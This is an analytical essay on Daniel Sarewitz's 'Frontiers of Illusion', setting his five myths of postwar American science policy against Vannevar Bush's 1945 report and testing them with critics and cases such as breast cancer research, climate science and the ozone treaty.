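# Daniel Sarewitz's Frontiers of Illusion and the Myths of Postwar Science Policy

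## The Bush report and the book written against it

In *Frontiers of Illusion* (1996), Daniel Sarewitz, an American earth scientist who moved into science policy, examines the reasons that scientists and politicians in the United States have given since 1945 for spending public money on research. He argues that these reasons rest on five beliefs, which he calls myths, and that the beliefs have served scientists better than they have served society. The book is largely an argument with *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report that the engineer Vannevar Bush sent to President Harry Truman in July 1945, and its title plays on the report's. Bush's report became the founding text of American science policy.

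### What Bush asked for

During the war Bush directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which put civilian scientists to work on military problems. In November 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt sent him four questions, at Bush's own prompting according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance. Roosevelt asked how the government could publish wartime findings without endangering security, continue the wartime work in medicine, and help research in public and private organizations, and how the country could find and train young scientists. About forty experts from industry, universities and government worked on the answers, according to the historian of science Gerald Holton in *What Place for Science in our Culture*, and Bush delivered them in under eight months.

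Bush had a strong wartime record to cite. Radar had helped to win the war, penicillin had saved the wounded, and the Army's death rate from disease had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second. Bush conceded that most war research had applied existing knowledge, and that penicillin reached the troops in time because the government coordinated its development. But he traced the medical advances to a backlog of findings from prewar basic research, meaning research done to understand nature without an immediate practical aim. In his account, the war had depleted that backlog. The same record could also support the conclusion that research is most useful when a government directs it at a problem, which is close to what Sarewitz later concluded.

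Bush repeatedly compared basic research to savings. He called it "scientific capital" and said it creates "the fund from which the practical applications of knowledge must be drawn". He reasoned that new products depend on new principles, which come from basic research. Nobody could predict which investigation would turn out useful, but he thought it statistically certain that some would. He therefore argued that the government should fund research on a broad front and let scientists choose their subjects. Firms would not pay enough for work with no commercial return in view, and Europe, whose discoveries American industry had long used, was in ruins. Bush also cited figures to suggest that application was outpacing discovery. Between 1930 and 1940, research spending by industry and government rose from $140 million to $309 million, while spending by colleges and universities rose from $20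 million to $31 million.

In return he promised health, jobs and defense. He argued that more and better research was essential to full employment, that progress against cancer and heart disease would probably come from discoveries in unrelated subjects, and that the country could no longer count on allies to hold off an enemy while it caught up. Bush qualified these promises, though his critics tend to leave that out. He wrote that science by itself was no panacea and could help the nation only "as a member of a team", and he admitted that some small firms never received any benefit from basic research.

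To run all this, Bush proposed a single National Research Foundation, with stable funds over several years and administrators who understood research. It would answer to the President and Congress but operate no laboratories of its own, and it would leave the method and scope of the work to the universities and institutes that did it. Congress took five years to create the National Science Foundation (NSF), in 1950. By then the National Institutes of Health, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Office of Naval Research had expanded their own programs, so NSF never became the sole patron of basic research Bush had wanted. As Turner and Chubin (2020) explain in *The Changing Temptations of Science*, the new agency settled on grants to individual scientists for projects of limited length. It chose among proposals by peer review, in which other researchers in the field judged them.

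### The linear model and the money

Later writers condensed Bush's reasoning into what they call the linear model of innovation, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development, and finally to products and social benefit. Each stage builds on the results of the one before, and nothing important flows back to earlier stages. Penicillin illustrates how the model is supposed to work. A bacteriologist notices that a mold kills bacteria, which is basic research. Chemists and doctors turn the active substance into a drug, which is applied research. Engineers then develop a way to make it in bulk, factories produce it, and hospitals everywhere adopt it.

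Such a model justifies a division of labor. In *Science: A Long Wave*, Mahmud Farooque (2026) describes the one that emerged after 1945. The federal government paid for basic research, and universities performed it. Agencies with practical missions did much of the applied work, and industry brought the results to market. Within the universities, scientists largely chose and judged the research. This arrangement is the postwar settlement, and Sarewitz's five myths are the beliefs he thinks sustain it.

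Federal funding for basic research grew from $265 million in 1953 to $38 billion in 2012, about twentyfold after inflation. The part that went to universities and colleges grew more than fortyfold. Sarewitz gives these figures in *Saving Science*, a 2016 essay for the magazine The New Atlantis, and credits Bush's rationale with much of the growth, but the figures alone cannot show that. Turner and Chubin point to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, as a spur to spending, and much of the money went through agencies responsible for health or weapons. Congress may have funded the research to get cures and missiles, and accepted the theory of free inquiry along with it.

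### Sarewitz's puzzle

Sarewitz saw the settlement come under strain while working on science policy in Congress. He spent four years there, first as a Congressional Science Fellow and then as a consultant to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The Cold War had supplied the most dependable argument for funding physics, and that argument was losing its force. His opening chapter is titled "The End of the Age of Physics". When the book appeared, he was running an environmental education institute at the Geological Society of America. In 1999 he helped found the Center for Science, Policy and Outcomes at Columbia University, which later moved to Arizona State University and became the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO). He ended his career as editor-in-chief of *Issues in Science and Technology*, according to CSPO's notice of his retirement.

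Sarewitz set out to explain why problems such as inadequate health care, weapons proliferation and economic inequality became harder to solve during fifty years of rapid progress in science and technology. Politicians and scientists kept prescribing more science for them. George E. Brown Jr., the California congressman who chaired the committee Sarewitz worked for, likewise complained that American leadership in science had not brought leadership in infant health, life expectancy or literacy. Holton thought this complaint unfair because it blamed science for the failures of decades of misdirected political leadership. He has a point, since a problem can persist even when research has helped, and nobody knows how bad it would be without that research. But if political leadership decides whether knowledge improves health or literacy, as Holton's objection implies, then a larger research budget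 guarantees neither, which partly supports Sarewitz.

By a myth Sarewitz means a widely held belief that guides and justifies policy and that people seldom test. It need not be wholly false. He names five:

- The myth of infinite benefit is the belief that more science and more technology will produce more public good.
- The myth of unfettered research is the belief that any scientifically reasonable line of basic research is as likely as any other to benefit society.
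- The myth of accountability is the belief that scientists meet their main ethical responsibilities by controlling the quality of their work, through peer review and the replication of results.
- The myth of authoritativeness is the belief that scientific information gives an objective basis for settling political disputes.
- The myth of the endless frontier is the belief that new knowledge stands apart from its moral and practical consequences in society.

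### Whether anyone held the linear model

Historians have since asked whether critics of the postwar settlement invented the view they attacked. David Edgerton, a historian of British science and technology, thinks they did. In *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy* (2009), he argues that no serious analyst believed the linear model, which he breaks into three claims: that basic research is the main source of technical innovation, that innovation proceeds in sequence, and that the resulting innovations are the main source of economic growth. Sir Henry Tizard, in effect the British government's chief scientific adviser, said in 1948 that the first need was to apply what people already knew. Anyone familiar with the budgets could see that the large sums went to developing existing techniques for armies and industries. In Edgerton's account, academics invented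 the model in the 1980s as a description of the past. It has been useful to reformers ever since because their own policies look new when earlier ones seem foolish.

But the people he cites were British insiders talking to other insiders. Tizard's beliefs are weak evidence of what American scientists told Congress when they asked for money.

The late Benoît Godin, who wrote the most detailed history of the idea, agreed with Edgerton that the model does not come from Bush but found it much older than the 1980s. In *The Linear Model of Innovation* (2006), he argued that natural scientists first tied applied research to basic research, business-school researchers then added development, and economists added production and diffusion. Godin thought official statistics were a main reason the model outlived its critics. His 2009 paper on Maurice Holland identifies a first full version from 1928.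 Holland directed the engineering and industrial research division of the National Research Council, which was then urging companies to build laboratories, and he promoted a "research cycle" running from basic research to commercial sale. Bush did not write the model down himself, but he had connections to people who did. He chaired Holland's division from 1936 to 1940. Backhouse and Maas also show that the economist Rupert Maclaurin, whom Godin credits with bringing the staged model into the academic study of innovation, worked with one of the committees that prepared material for Bush's report.

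Bush did write of a fund of basic knowledge. Zachary Pirtle, an engineer and now deputy director of CSPO, observes in *A better mythology for science?* (2026) that even Edgerton accepts that Bush's prose implies a reservoir of such knowledge from which practice draws. Pirtle calls Edgerton's denial of the linear model "technically correct but practically irrelevant", because engineers and program managers in government still work as though science came first. His evidence is mostly his own experience of federal agencies, but NSF's reissue of Bush's report for its 75th anniversary also supports him. NSF's director, France Córdova, opened her foreword with Bush's sentence that basic research is "the pacemaker of technological progress" and called it as relevant as in 1945. Twenty-nine years earlier, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg had written that everyone knew the linear model was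 dead. Because agency heads still repeat the belief after scholars have rejected it, it is a fair example of a myth in Sarewitz's sense.

In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, published a year after Sarewitz's book, the political scientist Donald Stokes criticized Bush's definition of basic research as work done "without thought of practical ends". His objection applies regardless of who believed in a sequence from basic to applied research. Stokes classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether it aims at a use. The physicist Niels Bohr sought only understanding when he worked out the structure of the atom, while Thomas Edison aimed only at use. Louis Pasteur did both, since his studies of microbes answered practical problems and helped to found a science. His work therefore doesn't fit on a single line from pure to applied research. If Stokes is right, a government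 can ask for useful research without giving up fundamental discovery, which removes a central reason for leaving the choice of subject entirely to scientists. Bush had partly recognized this himself when he described much of the research done by government agencies as "intermediate in character" between basic and applied.

Farooque, a colleague at CSPO who counts Sarewitz as an intellectual mentor, raises a different difficulty for him. He argues that American policy has been correcting the linear model since the 1970s. By then productivity had stalled, energy prices had jumped, and scientific strength no longer seemed to turn into industrial strength. Americans had invented the transistor and the integrated circuit, yet by the mid-1980s Japanese firms were taking the semiconductor market through better manufacturing. The government responded with new institutions. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980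 encouraged universities to patent and license what they discovered with federal money. Engineering research centers brought companies onto campuses, and in 1987 a consortium called SEMATECH began to coordinate chipmakers. Farooque is criticizing a 2026 White House science report for rejecting the linear model as though nobody had done so before, but his argument also bears on *Frontiers of Illusion*, published in 1996. He recalls that by the mid-1990s neither scholars nor leading science officials disputed the model's limits.

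The corrections, however, had the narrow aim of connecting laboratories to firms. Farooque himself says that Bayh–Dole helped make patents and licensing revenue convenient stand-ins for social benefit, and that neither Stokes's diagram nor the new institutions settled who was to gain from useful research. A university that now counts patents as well as papers is still counting outputs, the direct products of research, while Sarewitz's puzzle concerns outcomes, meaning changes in people's health, income or safety.

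If the historians are right, Sarewitz cannot say that Bush laid down a staged theory which Washington followed for fifty years. This weakens his account of the five myths much less, because none of them depends on the stages. The myth of infinite benefit requires only that more knowledge be better for the public. Bush's praise of "the free play of free intellects" matches the belief in unfettered research almost word for word, and his rule that universities should control their own research left scientists to police themselves. The myth of authoritativeness concerns the use of science in political disputes, which the linear model does not address.

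Unfettered research is the most open to challenge of the five myths, and the challenge comes from Sarewitz's own later work. *Saving Science* argues that the Defense Department, by steering research toward military needs, did more than free inquiry to produce computers, jet aircraft and satellites. This fits Edgerton's account of where most of the money went. Free inquiry was therefore never a good description of how the government spent most of its research money, though scientists used the idea to argue that they should be left alone with their share.

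## Infinite benefit, unfettered research and accountability

Three of the myths Sarewitz identifies together justify funding scientists and letting them govern themselves. If more research always brings more public good, the government should fund more of it. If nobody can tell which research will prove useful, scientists may as well choose what to study. And if peer review keeps the work sound, scientists meet their main duty to the public by doing sound work.

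### Infinite benefit

People who believe that more science means more public good tend to argue about the size of the research budget. Sarewitz complains about this in *Does Science Policy Matter?*, an article for Issues in Science and Technology. He describes an appeal for funds whose author collected letters from 250 scientists, many of them unhappy about money, and inferred that basic research was growing poor, while acknowledging that its funding had risen steadily. Sarewitz replies that small changes in the budget reveal almost nothing about whether research serves the goals that justify it.

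Judging whether research has benefited society requires looking past its outputs to its outcomes. A laboratory can count its papers and patents at the end of a grant, but outcomes come later and also depend on prices, hospitals, employers and governments.

Research can help people by solving a problem directly, as a vaccine does, or by giving firms new things to sell and so raising incomes. In the chapter "Pas de Trois", which Deborah Johnson and Jameson Wetmore reprinted in their anthology *Technology and Society*, Sarewitz follows research through the market to explain how a product can raise incomes without solving a problem. He imagines a company that invents a test for an inherited risk of cancer. The company hires people, attracts investors and adds to economic growth whether or not the test makes anyone healthier, and he remarks that video games or assault weapons would serve the economy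 equally well. In his account, consumer demand and profit are the main filters between laboratory and society, and curing a disease or saving energy is only a secondary filter. He doesn't deny that research may improve life on balance, but he argues that nothing in the market ensures it.

The market also favors people who can pay. Using World Bank figures, Sarewitz reported that developing countries bore 90 percent of the world's burden of disease, a measure that combines early death with disability. The tropical diseases that caused most of that burden received 5 percent of the world's biomedical research spending.

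Sarewitz, Foladori and colleagues gave a starker example in *Science Policy in Its Social Context* (2004): more than 90 percent of people with AIDS could not afford the drugs that kept patients alive in rich countries. Public money typically pays for fundamental research, while companies do more and more of the applied work. Companies have to recover their costs, so they pursue products with high returns, often patent them, and charge what the market will bear. They also design treatments for clinics in wealthy countries.

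If at most ten of a hundred patients can get the drugs, a new drug twice as effective would still help only those ten. A price cut that let ten more people afford the old drug would double the number treated without any new science. An agency that measures progress by counting drugs and patents would count the new drug but not the price cut.

Sarewitz and his colleagues found the same bias in the partnerships that charities, governments and drug companies had formed to work on neglected diseases, which numbered more than ninety by then. Because the partnerships generally held patents on what they produced, they gained more from inventing new vaccines than from distributing old ones. The 2004 paper was also too pessimistic about efforts to cut the price of AIDS drugs, which came some fifteen years after the first large research programs. By 2023 about three quarters of people with HIV worldwide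 were receiving treatment, largely through cheap generic drugs and foreign aid. Lower prices and clinics got the drugs to patients, as the paper's argument implies, but the drugs would not have existed without the research.

Economists have the best evidence on the other side. In 1957 Robert Solow attributed most of the growth in American output per hour to technical change, which he measured as the growth that additional capital did not explain. By 1993 the Clinton administration was crediting technology with as much as two-thirds of productivity growth since the Depression. Other economists have estimated the return on public research itself, and Sarewitz and colleagues, citing Zvi Griliches, accept that it is apparently significant. If a dollar of research returns much more than a dollar to the economy, a bigger budget looks justified whether or not any particular drug succeeds.

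Solow's residual includes everything that raises output apart from labor and capital, such as better management and private engineering, so it does not isolate the value of government research. Estimates of the return on research mostly value what people produce and buy. They count a sale to a rich patient at its full price, but may not count a death at all if the patient could not afford the drug that would have prevented it. The estimates also average over past spending, so they do not show whether the next dollar would do as well or whether a different mix of research would do better. High returns are a good reason to fund research, but they give little reason to expect that it will solve the problems named in the funding request.

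Sarewitz's next chapter, "Science as a Surrogate for Social Action", is about what happens when politicians expect research to take the place of social action. Its three parts cover medicine ("Sickness Care"), weapons ("The Best Defense") and the engineering of people ("Tailoring People to Taste"). A government that pays for research on a problem can appear to be acting on it without confronting anyone who profits from the way things are. The 2004 paper gives a good example from Sardinia after the Second World War, where the anthropologist Peter Brown tested the idea that malaria was holding back the economy. He found that malaria reduced the peasants' production by less than 10 percent, while landowners took 30 percent of it in rent. A malaria vaccine might still have been easier to get than land reform, and worth having, but it would not have brought the prosperity its supporters promised.

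A defender of research can answer that a technical remedy is often the only one available, because a vaccine, unlike land reform, can work without a good government. Some of Sarewitz's own figures support this argument. Between 1960 and 1992, the gap in life expectancy between rich and developing countries fell from 23 years to 12. He gives most of the credit for continuing progress to institutions that supplied clean water, schooling and basic health care, but he acknowledges that vaccines and the new crops of the Green Revolution, both products of research, also mattered. Smallpox is probably the fairest example. Health workers eradicated it with a freeze-dried vaccine and a system for finding and containing outbreaks, and neither would have been enough alone.

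### Unfettered research

The myth of unfettered research supports funding on a broad front, with researchers choosing the subjects. Its defenders usually point out, correctly, that nobody can predict in detail where a discovery will lead, but they are wrong to conclude that it makes no difference which subjects the government favors. Nobody can say which malaria laboratory will find a better vaccine, or whether any will, but a world with fifty malaria laboratories is more likely to get one than a world with none.

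Advocates of basic research say its benefits are unpredictable, and they cite successes such as a study of electric fields and cell division that led to a cancer drug, and work on how atomic nuclei absorb radio waves that led to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Sarewitz argues in "Pas de Trois" that if progress were really that unpredictable, research would be no more likely to yield a cure for cancer than a new weapon, and nobody could honestly ask for money by promising the cure. Such unpredictability would be acceptable only in economic terms, since any discovery that leads to something people will buy adds to growth. Sarewitz thinks the resemblance to free-market thinking is not a coincidence. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1962 that an "invisible hand" coordinates independent scientists, and that attempts to guide them toward other purposes only deflect science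 from its advance. The Reagan administration cut many domestic programs but supported basic research, which let it pay for innovation without choosing among industries.

In practice, governments have always had priorities. In 1920, agriculture took 40 percent of the federal civilian research budget and natural resources took 25 percent. By the 1990s their shares were about 4 and 6 percent, and defense and space together took almost 70 percent of all federal spending on research and development. Much of that money paid for building things, so a defender could say that the belief in free inquiry never applied to it. Still, these budgets determined which fields would have jobs, instruments and students, and researchers had to follow their curiosity within those limits.

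The book's chapter on this myth divides the limits on research into "external fetters" and "internal fetters". Sarewitz returned to the external ones in *Social Change and Science Policy* (1997). By then, activists had changed the rules for trials of AIDS drugs, reduced the bias against women in clinical trials and made scientists more careful about experiments on animals. He concluded that these changes had not harmed science. However, he offered no measure of harm, and most of the changes affected how researchers worked more than what they studied. They show that science can survive outside pressure, but not that outsiders choose research subjects well.

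Sarewitz discusses the internal fetters on research under the heading "The Maleness of the System". Feminist critics of the time made two complaints that explain why a male-dominated system would limit research, and both appear in *Towards a Female Friendly Philosophy of Science* (1993). Women had filled the lower and middle ranks of science but barely reached the top, and medical researchers had often left females out of animal studies and clinical trials. When scientists are free to choose their subjects, the choice belongs to those already in the system. If the people who choose the questions and judge the proposals come mostly from one group, they will tend to miss questions that matter to others, even without intending to exclude anyone.

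Scientists have reason to fear political control of research. Stalin's government backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko against genetics and badly damaged Soviet biology. Sarewitz rightly answers that democratic influence differs from a dictator's, but he concedes that the richest and best-organized interest groups could come to dominate the research agenda.

A better objection is that a search for useful results can miss the most useful ones. The World Economic Forum's *Can we really measure the impact of research?* (2015) warns that funders with tight budgets are tempted to favor projects with demonstrable short-term returns, although some of the most useful breakthroughs came from sustained basic research or as by-products of unrelated work. Several scientists and writers made the same argument in *Must Science Be Useful?* (2017), a set of replies to Sarewitz's essay *Saving Science*. The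 astronomer Michael Merrifield quoted the physicist J. J. Thomson, who thought that research aimed at finding bullets in wounded soldiers might have produced better probes, but never the X-rays that army doctors used in the First World War. Kenneth Silber gave the example of rapamycin, a compound from a soil bacterium that scientists brought back from Easter Island while studying why the islanders did not get tetanus. A drug company found the compound, saw no clear medical use and meant to destroy it, but a curious researcher kept it in his freezer. It turned out to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs.

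Sarewitz answered some of these cases well. Alexander Fleming was studying resistance to infection when he found penicillin, and physicists built the World Wide Web because they needed to share information. Radio astronomy, which Merrifield credited with an advance behind Wi-Fi, grew out of attempts at Bell Labs to reduce noise on overseas telephone calls. But Sarewitz said nothing about X-rays or rapamycin, which are harder for him to answer. Both sides also choose examples that suit them, and a list of successes cannot show what share of either kind of research succeeds. The cases still support keeping some research free of practical aims, but that is a much weaker claim than that all lines of research are equally promising. The Defense Department, for example, set priorities without demanding quick results when it paid universities to build up computer science.

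### Accountability

The myth of accountability lets a government spend public money on research and leave other researchers to judge the results. One objection is that, even if quality control works perfectly, reviewers can establish that a finding is sound, and other laboratories can repeat it, without anyone asking whether it was worth having or who will bear the consequences.

David Guston, a scholar of science policy, thinks this picture of self-government is out of date. In *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, he treats the government as an employer that cannot easily tell good scientists from bad ones or see how hard they work once funded. Peer review addresses the first problem by letting some of the candidates choose whom to fund. But it lacked broad support as a way to distribute federal money just after the war, so it cannot have been part of any original bargain. Monitoring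 and incentives have since replaced trust. Guston's history usefully corrects the older picture. The new monitoring can make scientists more honest and productive, but it leaves them as unaccountable for outcomes as before unless it also covers how their results are used.

By 2016 Sarewitz had gone further, arguing in The New Atlantis that quality control itself was failing. He cited a biotechnology company that tried to confirm 53 landmark studies and succeeded with six, and psychologists who repeated a hundred published experiments and reproduced the results of 39 percent. He also noted that more than a thousand papers on breast cancer had used a cell line that turned out to be skin cancer. He blamed the way universities reward scientists, who need grants, publications and citations to advance. New, positive results bring all three. Reviewers compete for the same money under the same pressures,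 so they are badly placed to resist them.

In 2015, leaders of American science had responded to such findings by saying that when scientists detect and correct errors, the system is working. Sarewitz thought correction came too late and too seldom. In 2012, researchers reported that the drug bexarotene cleared Alzheimer's plaques from the brains of mice. Later attempts to reproduce the result failed, but by then some 500 papers had cited it.

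Sarewitz's remedy is to tie research to practical problems. "Technology keeps science honest," he writes, meaning that a jet will not fly and a vaccine will not protect a child unless the underlying science is right. He says the same of people who need an answer and can judge whether they have one. Jeff Marqusee, who ran environmental research for the Defense Department, stopped a well-designed project on signs of stress in a protected species because it would have produced many correlations but no help for the manager of a military base. Marqusee admitted that the project might have led to something useful anyway.

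The essay's longest example is breast cancer. In 1992 Congress gave the Army $210 million for research on the disease, and the Army let patients' advocates, led by the lawyer Fran Visco, help choose the projects. Reviewers at the National Institutes of Health had repeatedly turned down a proposal for a drug aimed at a specific biological target, because most experts thought such drugs would not work. The Army program funded it, and the studies led to Herceptin, one of the most important breast cancer drugs in decades. The lead scientist credited the advocates. This is the essay's best evidence that peer reviewers can be too conservative and that outsiders can correct them. It is still only one success, and Visco herself was disappointed with the program because she thought scientists had benefited most from the $2 billion her group had helped bring in. Her organization then set a deadline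 of 2020 for ending breast cancer, but the disease was still common when that date passed.

The fields Sarewitz chooses as examples also weaken his argument. Most of his failures come from biomedicine, where researchers have always had practical aims. He explains this by saying that the link between laboratory and patient is too loose. Mice do not naturally get Alzheimer's disease, so researchers study an imitation of it and discover only in human trials that they have learned little about the illness. Of 244 compounds that reached the trial stage between 2002 and 2012, regulators approved one. In physics, by contrast, Sarewitz admires the detection of gravitational waves, which had no practical application to check its results. The biologist Stephen Curry replied that experiment and observation are themselves a strict check.

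Sarewitz also suggests, following the physicist Alvin Weinberg, that physics is reliable because every hydrogen atom is the same, while brains, tumors and economies vary. If that is the main reason, ties to technology explain less than he claims, because giving a brain scientist a practical goal doesn't make brains more alike.

Other critics accept the problems Sarewitz describes but explain them in the opposite way. *The Cultural Contradictions of Modern Science* (The Hedgehog Review, 2016) attributes them to competition and to pressure from markets and governments, which drive young people out of research, and proposes more time and freedom as the remedy. Sarewitz partly agreed, telling one correspondent that the obsession with publications, grants and citations damages science whether one wants it free or useful.

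The most persuasive reply in The New Atlantis came from Jeff Tsao of Sandia National Laboratories and Venkatesh Narayanamurti of Harvard. They had seen science and technology speed each other's progress, as with the transistor, but in their experience "the benefit is situational". Curiosity drove early quantum mechanics, which later advanced together with the transistor and other devices and is now starting to do the same with quantum computing. Requiring useful applications at every stage would have done harm at the start. They also borrowed an example from the sociologist Robert Merton. Geneticists study fruit flies because flies are convenient for working out heredity, and a funder who insisted on useful subjects might never have paid for this research. Tsao and Narayanamurti also expected young fields to make errors, as physics once had with the ether. Sarewitz answered that the overproduction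 of papers and the failed replications look more like problems of old institutions than of young sciences, and that they occur in mature fields too.

Sarewitz conceded that governments should support pure research and protect it from calls for relevance. He endorsed Weinberg's idea of treating it as overhead, with politicians setting its share of all technical spending, but he named no figure. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how large the protected share should be. His position also creates a problem for his account of scientific honesty. Research in the protected share would have no technology to test it and no user to satisfy, so its quality would depend on the peer review that he says has failed.

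## Authoritativeness, the endless frontier, and the book's proposals and reviews

Sarewitz's last two myths concern the use of scientific knowledge outside the laboratory. Politicians draw on it in their disputes, and companies and armies make things with it. Scientists tend to claim influence over the disputes but deny responsibility for the products.

### Authoritativeness

The belief that scientific information can settle political disputes supports a common government policy of funding research on a disputed danger and waiting for the results before acting. Sarewitz noted in *Science and Environmental Policy* (2000) that in the late 1990s the United States was spending $1.8 billion a year on climate research that officials justified as a guide to policy. *Frontiers of Illusion* examines the belief through three cases.

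He discussed DNA fingerprinting under the heading "Disorder in the Court." By the late 1980s American juries were hearing that the odds of a coincidental match were one in millions, and a conviction could depend on that number. Laboratories calculated it by multiplying the frequencies of separate genetic patterns. If one person in twenty has a given pattern at each of four independent sites in the genome, one in 160,000 should have all four. But if each pattern occurs in one person in ten within the defendant's own ethnic community, one in 10,000 people there should have all four. In 1991 the geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl argued in the journal Science that nobody had enough data on such communities. Other geneticists replied in the same issue that the differences hardly mattered. Careless laboratory work was a separate worry. In a New York murder case in 1989, experts for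 the prosecution and the defense jointly declared the DNA evidence unreliable.

More research narrowed this dispute. Surveys of many populations showed that differences between communities seldom changed the odds enough to matter. In 1994 Eric Lander, who had testified for the defense in New York, and Bruce Budowle of the FBI announced in Nature that the argument was over. Prosecutors and defense lawyers wanted opposite verdicts, but they agreed on what a correct match was, and scientists could check their methods on samples from known sources. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, accepts that research can reduce uncertainty to some extent when a problem is well bounded. DNA fingerprinting seems to have been such a problem, which makes it the weakest of his three cases, although judges had to rule for years before the geneticists agreed.

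Climate change is a far less bounded problem. When the book appeared, governments were deciding whether to commit to cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Scientists could not say how much warming to expect, how it would affect particular regions, or how much warming people had already caused. Sarewitz thinks more research failed to end the political dispute because of what he calls an "excess of objectivity", meaning that climate involves so many sciences that each side can assemble a respectable set of facts.

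Sarewitz gives the example of six prominent scientists who circulated a statement that "global climatic disruption is under way" and urged the United States to cut emissions. The climate modeler Tom Wigley objected that none of the six was an authority on climate data. John Holdren, one of the signers, answered that ecologists, foresters and energy analysts also had relevant knowledge. Sarewitz thought both men had a point, because a small rise in temperature may leave the climate system intact and still upset an ecosystem. Politicians could therefore quote Wigley to justify waiting or Holdren to justify acting.

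Research can also widen uncertainty. At Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, more than a decade of government studies suggested that between 0.1 and 1 millimeter of water a year seeped through the rock. Outside reviewers then pushed the Energy Department to dig a tunnel. There, 300 meters down, scientists found traces of fallout from Cold War bomb tests, so water had reached that depth in under fifty years. A panel of seven experts raised the range to between 1 and 30 millimeters a year. Sarewitz concludes that estimates look most certain when few institutions have a stake in them. But the tunnel also corrected a serious error, and a government deciding where to bury nuclear waste is better off knowing about it.

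His other evidence comes from a National Research Council climate panel he served on from 2001 to 2003. The panel's draft warned that there was "no guarantee that further research will soon reduce the uncertainty" in climate projections. Reviewers objected, and by his account the panel learned that the report would not be published unless the passage was removed. The standard estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius for more than twenty years, despite much better models.

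Research did eventually narrow that range. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put it at 2.5 to 4 degrees and called human influence on warming unequivocal. A mismatch between satellite and surface temperatures, which Sarewitz had offered in 2004 as credible material for doubters, largely disappeared once scientists corrected errors in the records. He was too pessimistic about the science but more accurate about American politics. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 and then, following elections, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

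Scientific findings had more effect on policy in Britain. After the IPCC reported in 2018 on the dangers of warming beyond 1.5 degrees, the government asked its advisers to reconsider the national target, and in 2019 Parliament raised it from an 80 percent cut in emissions to net zero. The main parties already agreed that emissions should fall, so scientists could help them decide how far. In 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the law containing the target, although the evidence for cutting emissions had not weakened.

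### Whether science saved the ozone layer

People who argue against Sarewitz most often cite ozone. In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the high-altitude ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Governments had to decide whether to restrict a profitable industry before anyone knew how much ozone would disappear. They signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after the warning, and Brooks (2012), in *Sherwood Rowland*, takes the delay as proof that good science is not enough to bring action. President Reagan called the treaty "a monumental achievement of science and diplomacy", according to Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators.

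Sarewitz discusses the ozone case under the heading "Getting It Right (by Accident)". In his 2004 paper he replies that governments were ready to cut CFCs before scientists had resolved the main questions, and that DuPont's invention of substitutes aligned business interests with the cuts. Pielke (2012), a political scientist who has often written with him, also argues that uncertainty did not prevent action and that substitutes changed the politics. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann, in *Ozone and climate governance* (2018), disputes the assumption that science drives policy, and with it the use of ozone as a model for climate. Even the physicist Art Hobson, who admires the treaty, says that governments agreed to it on the basis of laboratory work and theory, without direct evidence from the atmosphere.

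Scientists who flew over Antarctica in 1987 remember it differently. In an account published by Red Flag, Bob Watson of NASA took raw measurements from southern Chile straight to the talks in Montreal and used them to silence the doubters. The data may well have helped at the end, but the negotiators had already been working for months, so the data cannot explain why there was a treaty to finish.

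Events after the Montreal Protocol are harder for Sarewitz to explain. The protocol required countries only to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Within two weeks, a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was already thinning over populated northern latitudes, and by the end of the month DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. In 1990, governments agreed to a full phase-out. The prospect of substitutes made DuPont's decision cheaper, but the company already had that prospect before the panel reported. The new findings apparently changed what DuPont thought was in its interest, so the agreement was less accidental than Sarewitz's heading suggests.

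His theory is also hard to test. If research settles a dispute, he can say that values and interests had already converged, and if it doesn't, he can say they hadn't. He made a rare prediction early in 2020, suggesting in Slate, as Origins recounts, that Covid-19 would ease American distrust of science because people everywhere were setting aside "their immediate interests and conflicting values" to slow it. Americans were soon fighting over masks, closed schools and vaccines. His failed forecast fits his theory, since people turned out to value different things, but it also shows how hard it is to tell in advance whether a society shares a goal.

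Other critics blame deliberate deception. The historian Erik Conway argues, according to Skeptic, that a group of politically conservative scientists and interests such as the tobacco industry spread doubt about smoking, ozone and global warming when the science was already settled. Sarewitz does not excuse manipulation but thinks removing it would change little, because honest scientists would still supply both sides with findings. That seems right about the costs of climate policy but wrong about whether smoking causes cancer. Tobacco companies are unlikely to have paid to spread doubt if findings had no influence on politics.

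Sarewitz wants politicians to argue about values first. He compares environmental disputes with the 2000 presidential election, in which George W. Bush's certified lead in Florida was 537 votes and machines had failed to count more than 175,000 ballots. Statisticians, psychologists and engineers could have studied those ballots for years, and who won would still have depended on what counts as a vote. Courts settled the election in 36 days, and most people accepted the result. For deadlocked environmental disputes he suggests, half playfully, a "quiet period" in which anyone who made a scientific claim in public debate would have to declare the values and interests behind it.

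But the election, unlike climate change, had a deadline and a court whose authority both sides recognized. Quiet would also favor those who gain from delay. Sarewitz admits that nobody would know about climate change without science. His example of acid rain is more useful. Ten years and $600 million of research produced no consensus on what to do. Congress acted in 1990 after tradable pollution permits had eased Midwestern lawmakers' fears, and scientists could then measure whether the policy worked.

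### The endless frontier

The myth of the endless frontier holds that new knowledge is separate from its moral and practical consequences. It differs from the myth of infinite benefit, which holds that science always does good. A physicist may expect a discovery to do great harm and still believe that the blame belongs to whoever misuses it. That physicist no longer believes the myth of infinite benefit but still accepts the endless frontier, and can go on choosing research without considering its effects.

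Sarewitz objects that scientists apply the separation unevenly. In 2004, he and his colleagues complained that scientists' advocates treat benefits as part of science itself but blame harms on outside causes. They pointed out that governments fund research on the promise of growth, although employers have often adopted new technology to cut jobs. Anyone who credits research with the growth should also count the lost jobs, and if social conditions produce both, neither is due to research alone.

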